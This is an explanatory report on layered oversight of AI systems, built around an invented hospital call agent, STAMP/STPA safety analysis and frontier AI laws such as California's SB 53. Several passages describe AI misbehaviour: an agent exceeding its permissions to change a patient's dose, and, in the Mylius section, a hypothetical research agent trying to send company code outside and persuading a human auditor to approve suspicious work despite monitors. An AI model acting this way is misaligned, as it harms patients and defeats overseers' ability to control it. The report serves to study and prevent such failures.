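# Multi-level control and information sharing in the governance of AI systems

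## The parties, the levels and the flow of information

In multi-level control of AI systems, several bodies, from legislatures down to the organisations that use the systems, each oversee part of how companies build AI and how it behaves in use. A legislature decides which harms matter and who must prevent them. Regulators turn that decision into duties, companies turn the duties into tests and working rules, and the people closest to a running system see whether the rules work. Information sharing is the exchange of instructions, test results and incident reports between these bodies, and of warnings between companies. When this exchange fails, a body with the power to correct a fault may learn of it too late or not at all.

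The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists data scientists, auditors, executives, end users, affected communities, suppliers, standards organisations and governments among the parties that can have a role in managing the risks of general-purpose AI. A full list would be longer, but six levels are enough to trace the flow of information.

### A hospital and its AI agent

A hospital might use an AI agent to answer patients' calls, look up their records and book their appointments. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions towards a goal with limited human supervision. The hospital's agent runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The separate company that trained the model is the developer (EU law calls it the provider). The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system in its own services.

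The example is invented, but it is typical of how health care organizations are starting to use AI agents. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the institute is extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina sites, after a pilot cut the share of calls going straight to triage nurses by nearly two thirds. OpenAI has agents that operate health record systems and insurers' portals, and *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) describes companies applying them to referrals and to insurers' advance approval of treatment. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare also connects to Epic, a widely used record system.

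| Level | What it sends down | What it learns from below |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Laws that name the harms to prevent | Regulators' reports, inquiries, public opinion |
| Regulator | Detailed duties, guidance, orders | Company filings, incident reports, audits |
| Developer's management and board | Company policy, budgets, decisions to release or hold back a model | Test summaries, safety reviews |
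| Developer's engineers | The model, its safeguards, instructions for use | Test results, usage data, deployers' complaints |
| Hospital (deployer) | The agent's task and permissions, rules for staff | Logs, complaints from staff and patients |
| Running system | Answers to callers, bookings, changes to records | Callers' replies, data in the records |

Real organisations are less tidy than this. The hospital has its own managers and board, and it answers directly to health regulators. The developer does not command the hospital as a ministry commands an agency, but it has power over the hospital through the contract and the model. Its engineers decide what the model can do, what it refuses and when a new version replaces it. The table puts them above the hospital because a change they make can alter how the hospital's agent treats callers the next day.

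The row for management and the board probably overstates current practice more than any other row. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers, which are their published rules on which risks they test for and what they do when a result crosses a threshold. The median score for risk governance, which covers who owns a risk, who can stop a release and who checks the work, was 20%. The median for dedicated risk committees at management level was zero, and no developer had a central function coordinating all its AI risk management. These scores are only for documents, and a company may have a committee that its framework leaves out. But an outsider could not tell from most of the frameworks who would receive an engineer's warning.

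### Rasmussen's ladder

The model of stacked levels comes from Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). Rasmussen's group at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous industrial plants. Accident records led the group to study the operators and their displays, then the people who planned the operators' work, then management, and finally the laws that shape what managers care about. His diagram runs from government at the top, through regulators and industry associations, the company, its management and its staff, to a hazardous process at the bottom. Laws, regulations, company policy and plans pass down through the levels, while logs, incident reports and safety reviews pass up. Later writers call the diagram the Rasmussen ladder, and *Reimagining the joint task force core competency framework* uses it under that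 name to classify the risks of running clinical trials.

Rasmussen complained that lawyers, sociologists, psychologists and engineers each studied one level, while accidents arose from interactions between levels and between departments. One of his cases was the ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had added equipment to the ship, let excess passengers and overloaded trucks aboard, moved the ship to a new route and put the crew under time pressure. Each was trying to do a local job cheaply, and none could see how the decisions combined. Something similar could happen at the hospital. Suppose it lets the agent cancel appointments as well as book them, in the same week that the developer releases a model that acts more readily without asking. Either change might be safe alone, but nobody at the hospital or the developer knows about both.

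### The control loop

Rasmussen treated safety as a control problem. In a control loop, a controller compares feedback with an objective and acts to reduce the difference. With a thermostat, for example, someone sets an objective of 20 degrees, a sensor (the thermometer) measures the room's temperature, and the controller switches on the heating if the reading is too low. The thermometer then registers the effect, and the cycle repeats.

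Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, divide the loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and point out that sensing almost never captures the whole environment. A thermostat responds to the temperature at the thermometer, so if the thermometer is above a radiator, the heating will shut off while the far side of the room is still cold, even though every component is working as designed.

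In the hospital, the objective might be that every caller with urgent symptoms reaches a nurse within five minutes. Call logs and nurses' complaints are the sensor. The hospital's safety staff are the controller, and they can rewrite the agent's instructions, remove some of its permissions or switch it off. The developer's engineers run a wider loop that covers many deployers. They compare test results and complaints with the company's own limits and act by changing the model. The regulator's loop is wider still, with filings and incident reports as its sensor and orders as its action. Each level controls the one below it and gets most of its information from it.

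In a stack of control loops, the parties being controlled, such as hospitals and developers, have plans of their own, unlike the heater that a thermostat controls. Chin and colleagues use the example of a delivery company, which sets the routes while each driver sets goals for the day's driving. The company delivers its parcels on time only if the drivers' goals fit its own (vertical alignment) and the goals of its different parts do not clash (horizontal alignment). If subordinates pursue something else, a controller will get the wrong result even when its instructions are correct. Safety engineers have formal methods for analysing such hierarchies.

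The control loops also run at different speeds. The hospital can change its agent's instructions in an afternoon. Rasmussen observed that management structures change more slowly than technology, and legislation more slowly still. He estimated that regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules. At that pace, a regulator's corrections would apply to models that their developers had withdrawn long before.

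### Objectives down, measurements up, warnings sideways

Objectives start out general, and Rasmussen noted that the ways of meeting them multiply as they pass down, so each level has to interpret them for local conditions. A law might require companies to protect the public from unreasonable risk. The regulator interprets this as a duty to test models before release, and the developer's management adds a limit on how often the model may give dangerous medical advice in tests. The hospital needs a rule its agent can follow, so it decides that any caller who mentions chest pain goes to a nurse. All four have done their jobs, but a caller who describes the pain as "tightness" is given an appointment for a later day because the agent's rule doesn't cover that word.

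Leaving the details to lower levels makes sense because the hospital, unlike the legislature, knows its callers. But the upper levels then need more information. Rasmussen described how this happened with broad safety duties that left the method to companies. People worried that nobody could enforce the duties, so governments made companies document what they were doing.

Measurements, by contrast, lose detail as they move up the levels. Thousands of call logs become a monthly count, and the count becomes a line in a board paper. Rasmussen wrote, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," and added that the information must be comparable with the objective. For example, the fall of nearly two thirds in calls going straight to nurses in Duke's pilot is a measure of workload. A hospital whose objective is patient safety needs to know the share of callers who should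 have reached a nurse and did not, which is much harder to collect.

The channel can also weaken as a system becomes familiar. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, followed an AI assistant at a university hospital in Brussels. After a month's pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened it to everyone, and over five months 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it. Users gave less feedback than during the pilot. Griot and colleagues concluded that routine use reduces voluntary reporting and that hospitals also need automated monitoring. The assistant found and summarised information for clinicians, who could notice a bad summary. Staff have less to report about an agent that acts while nobody watches. The Brussels assistant also ran entirely within the hospital's network, which protects patients' privacy but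 means that a model's developer learns only what the hospital chooses to pass on.

Some events need to be reported up individually, because an average would hide them. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. For agents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US standards institute NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, uses a narrower term, the control incident. This is an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by its operator, whether or not anyone outside is affected. If the hospital's agent has permission only to book appointments but changes a patient's dose, that is a control incident. If it tries to change the dose but fails because the record system is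 down, that is a near miss, and the hospital learns as much about the agent as it would have from the incident.

A report is of little use until it reaches someone who can act on it and the correction comes back. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, used a simulation to look for where this process fails. They had a language model play four roles at a lender, from the owner of an AI system up to a senior executive, and apply NIST's risk management framework to difficult cases. Across 120 responses, the simulated staff generally turned the framework into tasks for their own job, but whether those tasks connected with anyone's authority to change something depended heavily on the role. The framework also fitted a self-contained scoring model better than an assistant built into the loan officers' work, and the hospital's agent resembles the assistant.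 A language model also scored the responses, in a separate step. The results suggest where to look for problems, but Simons and Broniatowski do not offer them as a prediction of how real employees behave.

Information passed between parties at the same level carries no authority, so the recipient can ignore it. For example, a developer that finds a phrase that makes agents reveal other patients' records might warn its competitors, or a health regulator might tell the AI regulator, or its counterpart abroad, about a pattern in complaints. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes this sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous, runs in many directions and serves collective learning, while an incident report is a formal notice, due within a set time, that typically goes one way from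 industry to an authority. The slides also warn against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. This worry is reasonable, because a company that expects a friendly warning to count as an official notification will ask its lawyers before sending one.

Information passed between developer and deployer crosses both a company boundary and a level. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a review of 19 frameworks, found one from the World Health Organization under which developers should tell deployers about a technology's potential risks before the deployers decide whether to adopt it. The parties' obligations to each other after that are less clear. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters to clarify. SI stands for "super intelligence", which has been the US government's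 term for AI since September 2026.

### Authority at the top, knowledge at the bottom

The legislature can bind everyone below it but knows the least about any particular model. A nurse who hears the agent mishandle a call knows exactly what went wrong but can change neither the model nor the law. The developer sits between them. Schiff (2026) writes in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* that developers have some of the strongest expertise, along with trade secrets and details of data and model design that governments lack. Schiff adds that these firms have natural incentives to secure favourable regulation and protect their lead.

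Better forms and faster channels could manage the problem of distance, but it is harder to get information from people who may gain by withholding it. A hospital that reports a dangerous booking risks a lawsuit and may lose a system that saves it money. An engineer who reports a bad test result can delay a release that colleagues have worked on for months, and a company that passes the result to a regulator risks an order that its competitors escape. Rasmussen found the same pattern in shipping. His map of tanker and ferry accidents shows that shipowners influenced the classification societies, the private bodies that certify ships as sound, and that the two together failed to inform legislators adequately. The inspectors in this measuring channel had reasons to please the owners.

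Problems can also go unreported without anyone concealing them. Rasmussen pointed out that where a system has several layers of defence, a breach of one has no visible effect. If the agent misjudges an urgent call but a nurse happens to ring the patient back an hour later, the patient is fine and the log shows a completed booking, so nobody learns of the mistake unless they look for it.

A party's incentive to share information also depends on who receives it. The hospital benefits from telling the developer about a fault, since the developer can repair it, but telling a regulator could lead to a fine. A central body with all the authority would still face this problem, because it would have to learn about the agent from the hospital and the developer.

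## Modelling oversight as a hierarchy of control loops

### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built on Rasmussen's ladder to develop STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a general model of accidents. Most earlier models traced a chain of events back to a broken part or a human mistake. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson objected that the start of such a chain is arbitrary, because an investigator can always go back one event further, and that many investigators stop when they reach someone to blame. The chain also fits badly when nothing broke. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander because its software mistook sensor noise for a sign that the craft had landed, even though every component worked as designed.

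In STAMP, an accident happens because the controls on a system fail to keep it within its safety constraints. The hospital's five-minute limit for urgent callers is one such constraint. Safety in this sense is a property of the whole system. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability, but its safety depends on the plant around it. Likewise, a language model that is safe for drafting letters may be dangerous when it sorts patients' calls.

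The controller in each loop also needs a process model, which is a picture of the thing it controls that feedback keeps up to date. Leveson argues that accidents most often result from a process model that no longer matches reality. In several industrial accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the control panel showed only that power had reached a valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had moved.

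Leveson's diagram has two hierarchies side by side, one for developing a system and one for operating it, whereas Rasmussen's has only one. Developers and operators need to exchange information because the developers' safety analysis depends on assumptions about how the system will be used. The designers of early pacemakers, for example, assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office while the device was programmed. Doctors later implanted pacemakers in children, and the analysis no longer held.

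*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) uses STAMP to explain the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted and produced gas. A protection system then closed the gas outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded.

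The operators had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was starting too slowly, so they added heat. The new catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites, but the hazard analysts at Moerdijk still believed it was harmless. The Dutch inspectors, who were short of resources, checked once a year that Shell had the right written procedures and made a few spot checks on whether staff followed them. Operators, analysts and inspectors each misunderstood the plant, and none of them received the information that would have corrected their mistake.

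### The four steps of STPA at the hospital

Engineers in aviation, defence and the car industry widely use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for such faults before they cause an accident. Leveson and John Thomas wrote its tutorial, the *STPA Handbook* (2018).

Analysts first name the losses, the outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable, and the hazards, the system states that would lead to a loss under the worst external conditions. For the hospital, a loss might be a patient's death. The matching hazard is that a caller with urgent symptoms has a routine appointment and no nurse knows about it. The choice of losses matters a great deal, because if the hospital lists only lawsuits and lost income, the analysts will look only for hazards that could lead to those.

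The second step is to draw the control structure, showing who can command what and what information they get back. The hospital's safety staff direct the agent and learn about it from call logs and nurses' complaints. The diagram alone exposes a gap, because no feedback arrow carries information about what happened to a caller after the booking.

Next, the analysts work out when each command would be unsafe. They consider four possibilities, shown in the table for the command to suspend the agent.

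| How the command can be unsafe | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Staff leave the agent running while it books urgent callers into routine appointments |
| Someone gives it and this creates a hazard | Staff suspend the agent on a busy morning, with too few nurses to answer the phones |
| It comes at the wrong time | Staff suspend the agent a week after the first missed emergency |
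| It lasts for the wrong time | Staff restore the agent before anyone has tested the new instructions |

The last step is to trace the causes. Suppose staff believe the agent handles urgent calls well and leave it running, because their weekly report shows that 198 of the 200 callers who mentioned chest pain reached a nurse within five minutes. But the report counts only callers whose words matched the agent's rule. Someone who complained of "tightness" appears in the log as a completed routine booking, and if an ambulance later takes that person to another hospital, that hospital keeps the record. After two months of good reports, the staff stop listening to a sample of calls, which was the only check that could have shown them that the agent was missing urgent cases.

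The hospital in this example needs new feedback rather than repairs, because nothing has malfunctioned. A nurse could review a random sample of routine bookings each week, and the hospital could ask neighbouring hospitals which of its callers they had admitted as emergencies.

The evidence that STPA finds more than older methods is promising but limited. Leveson describes a comparison at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an expert team using HAZOP, the process industry's usual method, produced 436 actions but missed a requirement, which later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate STPA team that knew nothing of the fire identified the cause with less than half the people and less than half the time. This comparison covers only one plant, and Leveson, who devised the approach, acknowledges that there are very few scientific comparisons and that many published ones have weak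 methods.

### What a reporting delay does

Even accurate feedback can cause trouble if it arrives late. A small model shows how. Let x be the deviation from the objective in a given week. Each week the controller removes a fraction k of the deviation in its latest report, but the report is d weeks old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

Suppose the hospital wants its agent to pass 500 calls a week to nurses. A model update raises the number to 600, so x is 100. Staff adjust the agent's instructions every week to remove 80% of the reported excess, so k is 0.8. The table gives the deviation from the target, in calls, for three reporting delays.

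| Week | No delay | One week's delay | Two weeks' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | −60 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | −76 | −60 |
| 5 | 0 | −28 | −140 |
| 6 | 0 | 33 | −156 |
| 7 | 0 | 55 | −108 |
| 8 | 0 | 29 | 4 |
| 9 | 0 | −15 | 129 |
| 10 | 0 | −38 | 215 |

With up-to-date reports, the excess is almost gone by week 3. With one week's delay, the staff's first correction reduces the excess to 20, but their report still shows 100, so they make the same correction again. The number of calls then falls well below the target, so some people who need a nurse do not reach one. These swings gradually die away. With two weeks' delay, the same rule makes the swings grow.

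The loop is stable only if 0 < k < 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)). The upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one period and about 0.62 with a delay of two. It comes from solutions in which the deviation is multiplied by the same number λ each period. Substituting x(t) = λ^t into the equation gives λ^(d+1) − λ^d + k = 0. The deviation dies away if every solution λ has an absolute value below 1, so the limit is the smallest positive k for which some λ has an absolute value of 1. Writing that λ as cos θ + i sin θ gives θ = π/(2d+1) and k = 2sin(θ/2), which equals 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)).

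Staff can cope with a delay by making smaller corrections. With two weeks' delay and k at 0.3, the deviation takes until week 5 to fall to 10, then overshoots to −26 before it eventually settles. A regulator that makes monthly corrections from figures a year old has to remove less than about an eighth of the reported deviation each time, or it will make the deviation worse.

The least realistic feature of this model is that its controller has no memory. Real staff would remember that they had already changed the instructions and would wait to see the effect. Leveson (2004) similarly writes that controllers facing late feedback need a process model that predicts when an action has taken effect. A controller with good predictions could safely make larger corrections than the formula allows.

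The model also needs the objective to be a single number. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025), which also describes AI governance as a control loop, expresses fairness in hospital triage as a cap on the difference between groups' rates of missed cases. That difference could serve as x. An objective such as "the agent must not mislead patients" is harder to express as a number. The model leaves out inaccurate reports, delays that vary, and several controllers acting at once. It also treats errors in opposite directions as if they cancelled out, although 60 extra calls to nurses in one week do not help the 60 people who should have reached a nurse the week before.

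Leveson notes that organisations commonly deal with delays by delegating control to lower levels, which get their information sooner. In the hospital, this means letting the staff on duty suspend the agent without asking the board or the developer.

### Beer's viable system model

Some events are too serious to leave to the lowest level and too urgent to send up through all the others. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, made room for them in his viable system model, which describes what an organisation needs in order to survive in changing surroundings. The model has five functions, and at the hospital they might look like this:

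- The clinics do the work.
- A shared appointment calendar stops the clinics from disrupting one another.
- The operations director sets their targets and divides up money and staff.
- A planning team watches for new AI models, new laws and changes in what patients need.
- The board decides what the hospital is for and settles conflicts between present and future needs.

Beer's model is recursive, so each clinic contains the same five functions on a smaller scale, and the hospital is one operating unit of a national health system. A clinic can therefore correct most of its own problems. Beer drew on Ashby's law, which holds that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as in the disturbances it must absorb.

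Routine reports go up through the levels, and each level shortens them. For emergencies, Beer added an alarm channel, which he called "algedonic" after the Greek words for pain and pleasure. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) applies the idea to companies' AI agents and describes it as a severity signal that bypasses the management hierarchy and reaches the accountable authority unfiltered. If the hospital's agent changed a patient's dose, the alarm would immediately go to the medical director as well as to the nurse in charge. Leveson's diagram includes an informal counterpart by listing whistleblowers among the upward channels.

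An alarm channel works only if people seldom use it. If the medical director gets an alert for every misplaced booking, she will ask an assistant to sort them, which brings back the filter Beer wanted to avoid. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance which events count as emergencies, and it may fail to foresee an important one.

Telukunta and colleagues also sorted documented failures of agents in commercial use into four layers: the single agent, groups of agents, the people supervising them and the engineering operations that run the whole fleet. They found that 82% of the failures involved more than one layer. This fits STAMP's emphasis on interactions, although the researchers devised the layers themselves and relied on public accounts of the failures.

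### STPA applied to frontier AI

Mylius (2025) writes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but describe no systematic way of finding hazards. To see what a systematic method would add, Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to send the company's code outside. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for this arrangement. The safeguards in it included AI monitors, a human auditor and a team that could shut the agent down.

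Mylius listed six losses, focused on the theft of intellectual property, and traced four unsafe control actions to their possible causes. Some causes were technical, such as the system ordering the agent's memory to be cleared but not checking that it had been. Others involved people. The agent might persuade the auditor to approve suspicious work, or the security team might detect an attempted theft but delay the shutdown because managers wanted to finish a project and the team had no authority to overrule them.

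Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss. The analysis found factors that the safety case had not covered, but that safety case was a sketch and was never meant to be complete. It was also one person's analysis of a system that existed only on paper, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same factors. The amount of work looks manageable, since Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that had probably led to at least four major incidents. However, that pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, not the behaviour of AI.

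*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists prompts to help analysts find AI-related causes, arranged by part of the control loop. The prompts for the controller's rules include officials relaxing a safeguard because they take a period without accidents as proof that it was unnecessary. Those for the process model include a controller underestimating an AI system because tests missed one of its capabilities. Feedback may also arrive too fast for people to respond, the opposite of the hospital's problem with late reports.

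Barrett and colleagues tried the prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agents search chat messages for bomb threats, and found them easy to apply. They left out the loops run by managers and regulators, as well as interactions between AI agents. Mylius's analysis does not extend beyond the company, so neither study tests STPA on the upper half of the hierarchy.

### A Dutch welfare tool

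*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because its control structure extends up to parliament. It examines a Dutch city's public register of the algorithms it uses, focusing on the entry for Avola, a tool that encodes the written rules on welfare and recommends whether an applicant qualifies. A caseworker makes the final decision.

The researchers first interviewed four members of the city's staff and drew a preliminary map of how the city controls Avola. They then held a workshop with two people from municipal ombudsmen's offices, which handle citizens' complaints about the city, and two from civil society organisations. Six of these eight people corrected and extended the map in two further sessions of three hours each. The researchers merged the results and carried out the STPA themselves.

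They found several hazards that a reader could not have identified from the register alone:

- The register presents the caseworker as a safeguard. It leaves out the conditions of the work, such as possible time pressure and the need to justify any departure from Avola's recommendation. A caseworker might therefore approve a mistake caused by out-of-date data.
- Each complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case, and the city kept no error statistics. A fault that affected many applicants could look like a series of unrelated complaints, and nobody would ask the contractor to correct it.
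- An ombudsman who wanted to know whether Avola applied the law correctly would find a mention of "legal tests" in the city's documents but no description of them.
- Organisations that wanted to take the city or the contractor to court might be unable to get the evidence they needed.

The register also recorded whether the city had assessed Avola's effects on fundamental rights, but the entry was simply "Yes". The researchers obtained the assessment and found that its response to a question about error rates was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The aldermen, the politicians who approve or reject such systems, rely on these assessments. de Troya and colleagues warn that stating only that an assessment took place may give the public a false sense of security.

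The sample is too small and narrow to show how often any of this happens. None of the eight participants was a caseworker, a welfare claimant or one of Avola's developers, so nobody could describe from experience how caseworkers treat the recommendations. The hazards are things that could go wrong, and the researchers found no evidence in the assessment that Avola had violated anyone's rights. It is also unclear how much the workshops contributed, because the missing error rate came from an internal document. The ombudsmen's staff added the least to the map. They found it foreign to their work, and one observed that the meeting of citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on it. The study does establish that this register entry gave outsiders too little information to judge whether the city had Avola under control.

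### When the analysis is mistaken for safety

An STPA report could create the same false sense of security as the Dutch register. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that good test results for an AI model do not show that the system around it is safe, and that organisations often carry out risk management as an end in itself. STPA covers the wider system, but a company can still produce the diagrams, file them and change nothing. Leveson explains that this happens with safety reviews in general because changes late in a project are so expensive that reviewers come under pressure to show that the design is safe. An inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 found that the aircraft's safety review had tried to show that it was safe instead of looking for dangerous features.

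Defenders of STPA can reply that it produces a list of ways a system could cause harm, not a pass or fail result. Leveson wants engineers to start the list early enough to influence the design. The list also records assumptions that people can keep checking. At Moerdijk, a routine check for changes in the catalyst could have shown Shell that its old tests no longer applied. Barrett and colleagues add that an analysis may show that nobody could control a proposed system, in which case the developer should not build it.

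This is a good defence of the method, but it does not prevent misuse. STPA does not require a developer to act on the findings or disclose them. A regulator that asks only whether a developer has done an analysis will be told "Yes", as readers of the Dutch register were. It would learn more by asking which of the listed scenarios the developer has not yet dealt with, and who is checking that the assumptions still hold.

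## How objectives set at the top become company rules

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to manage catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty. These laws leave developers to write most of the rules that turn a legislature's objective into decisions about particular models. None of the laws sets a test that every model must pass before release.

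### From a statute to a release decision

California's governor signed the first of the state laws, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) described it as a new baseline for transparency. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

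- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out most of what could go wrong at the hospital. If a faulty update led the agent to give 60 urgent callers routine appointments, and all of them came to serious harm, the event still wouldn't count because the model had done none of the three things.

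A large developer must publish a safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the statute) covering ten subjects. These include the thresholds for deciding whether a model has dangerous capabilities, the safeguards the developer applies as a result, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer chooses the thresholds and tests, and decides whether to proceed with the release or internal use.

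The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California adopted far lower figures five months later. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI set a "High" threshold at the point where a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. OpenAI committed not to release a model above that threshold until it had safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk. An internal advisory group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, the company's leaders decided, and a board committee oversaw them.

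In July 2025 OpenAI applied these rules to ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI's tests found no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution the company treated it as High and released it with the extra safeguards. The framework affected the product through OpenAI's judgement, and another company could have judged differently.

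Developers can define "meaningful" help differently. Suppose two developers each ask volunteers with basic training to do a harmless task that resembles making a weapon. In both tests, 10 out of 100 succeed without the model and 25 out of 100 with it. Under one developer's framework, doubling the success rate counts as meaningful help, so the company has to add safeguards before release. The other developer's framework sets the threshold at tripling, so the company can release the model as it is. Both companies have followed their frameworks and complied with SB 53.

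A developer can also change its threshold without anyone's approval, though SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own published framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. This gives legal force to rules the company wrote for itself. The drawback is that a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less, since a vague commitment is harder to break than a precise one.

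### Prescribing conduct, results or plans

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), with food safety as one of their examples. A government that wants safe milk can prescribe conduct, such as heating milk to a set temperature. It can instead prescribe a result, such as a maximum bacteria count per litre, and let dairies choose their methods. Under management-based regulation, the government requires each dairy to work out where contamination could enter its own process, then write and follow a plan to prevent it.

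Coglianese and Lazer argued that the best kind of regulation depends on the industry. Prescribing conduct works when companies are so alike that one method suits them all, and prescribing results works when inspectors can measure the results at a reasonable cost. Management-based regulation is useful when companies vary and results are hard to measure.

Results are hard to measure in frontier AI. A regulator cannot wait for catastrophes to happen, and a test of whether volunteers can do a harmless task is only a proxy for the harm the regulator wants to prevent. The companies may not vary enough, since a handful of developers train broadly similar models. But their methods change so quickly that a rule about conduct could be obsolete before it took effect, especially if regulators still write detailed rules as slowly as Rasmussen observed.

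SB 53 is close to pure management-based regulation. The conduct it prescribes is mostly disclosure. For example, when a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law does not prescribe results, such as a maximum success rate for novices using a model. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill a "light-touch approach" and said it was narrower than its predecessor, which the governor had vetoed.

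### What the American laws and the AI Act require

The three state laws share their main definitions. The EU's duties cover a different group of models and carry much larger fines.

| Law | Whom the main duties cover | When they apply | Who enforces them | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Since 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
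| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | From 1 January 2027 | Attorney General, with a new office that can write rules | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Law from 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General | As in New York |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

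Developers that exceed the states' computing threshold but not the revenue threshold have lighter duties. For instance, they must publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, but they don't need a framework. The civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers, so smaller ones face few consequences if they don't comply.

New York's law was originally more demanding. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it into line with California's. Some differences remain. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended text, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they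 handle each of the ten subjects, which should discourage vague promises. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, that can write rules and add reporting requirements. To operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement with this office identifying its owners and the contacts who must answer official inquiries.

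Illinois added a yearly audit when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that no other state requires a yearly independent audit of a developer's compliance. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must also assess whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry out its framework. But because the audit checks compliance, an auditor could confirm that a developer had kept to a very lax threshold.

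Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the states have in effect set a national standard, because developers operate in all of them. The second view seems right about the content of a framework, since the lists of ten subjects are almost identical. Developers will notice the differences mainly when they deal with officials and auditors.

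The EU has an additional level between the statute and the company, a code of practice. The AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the code sets out how they can do it. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties in some other way. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them.

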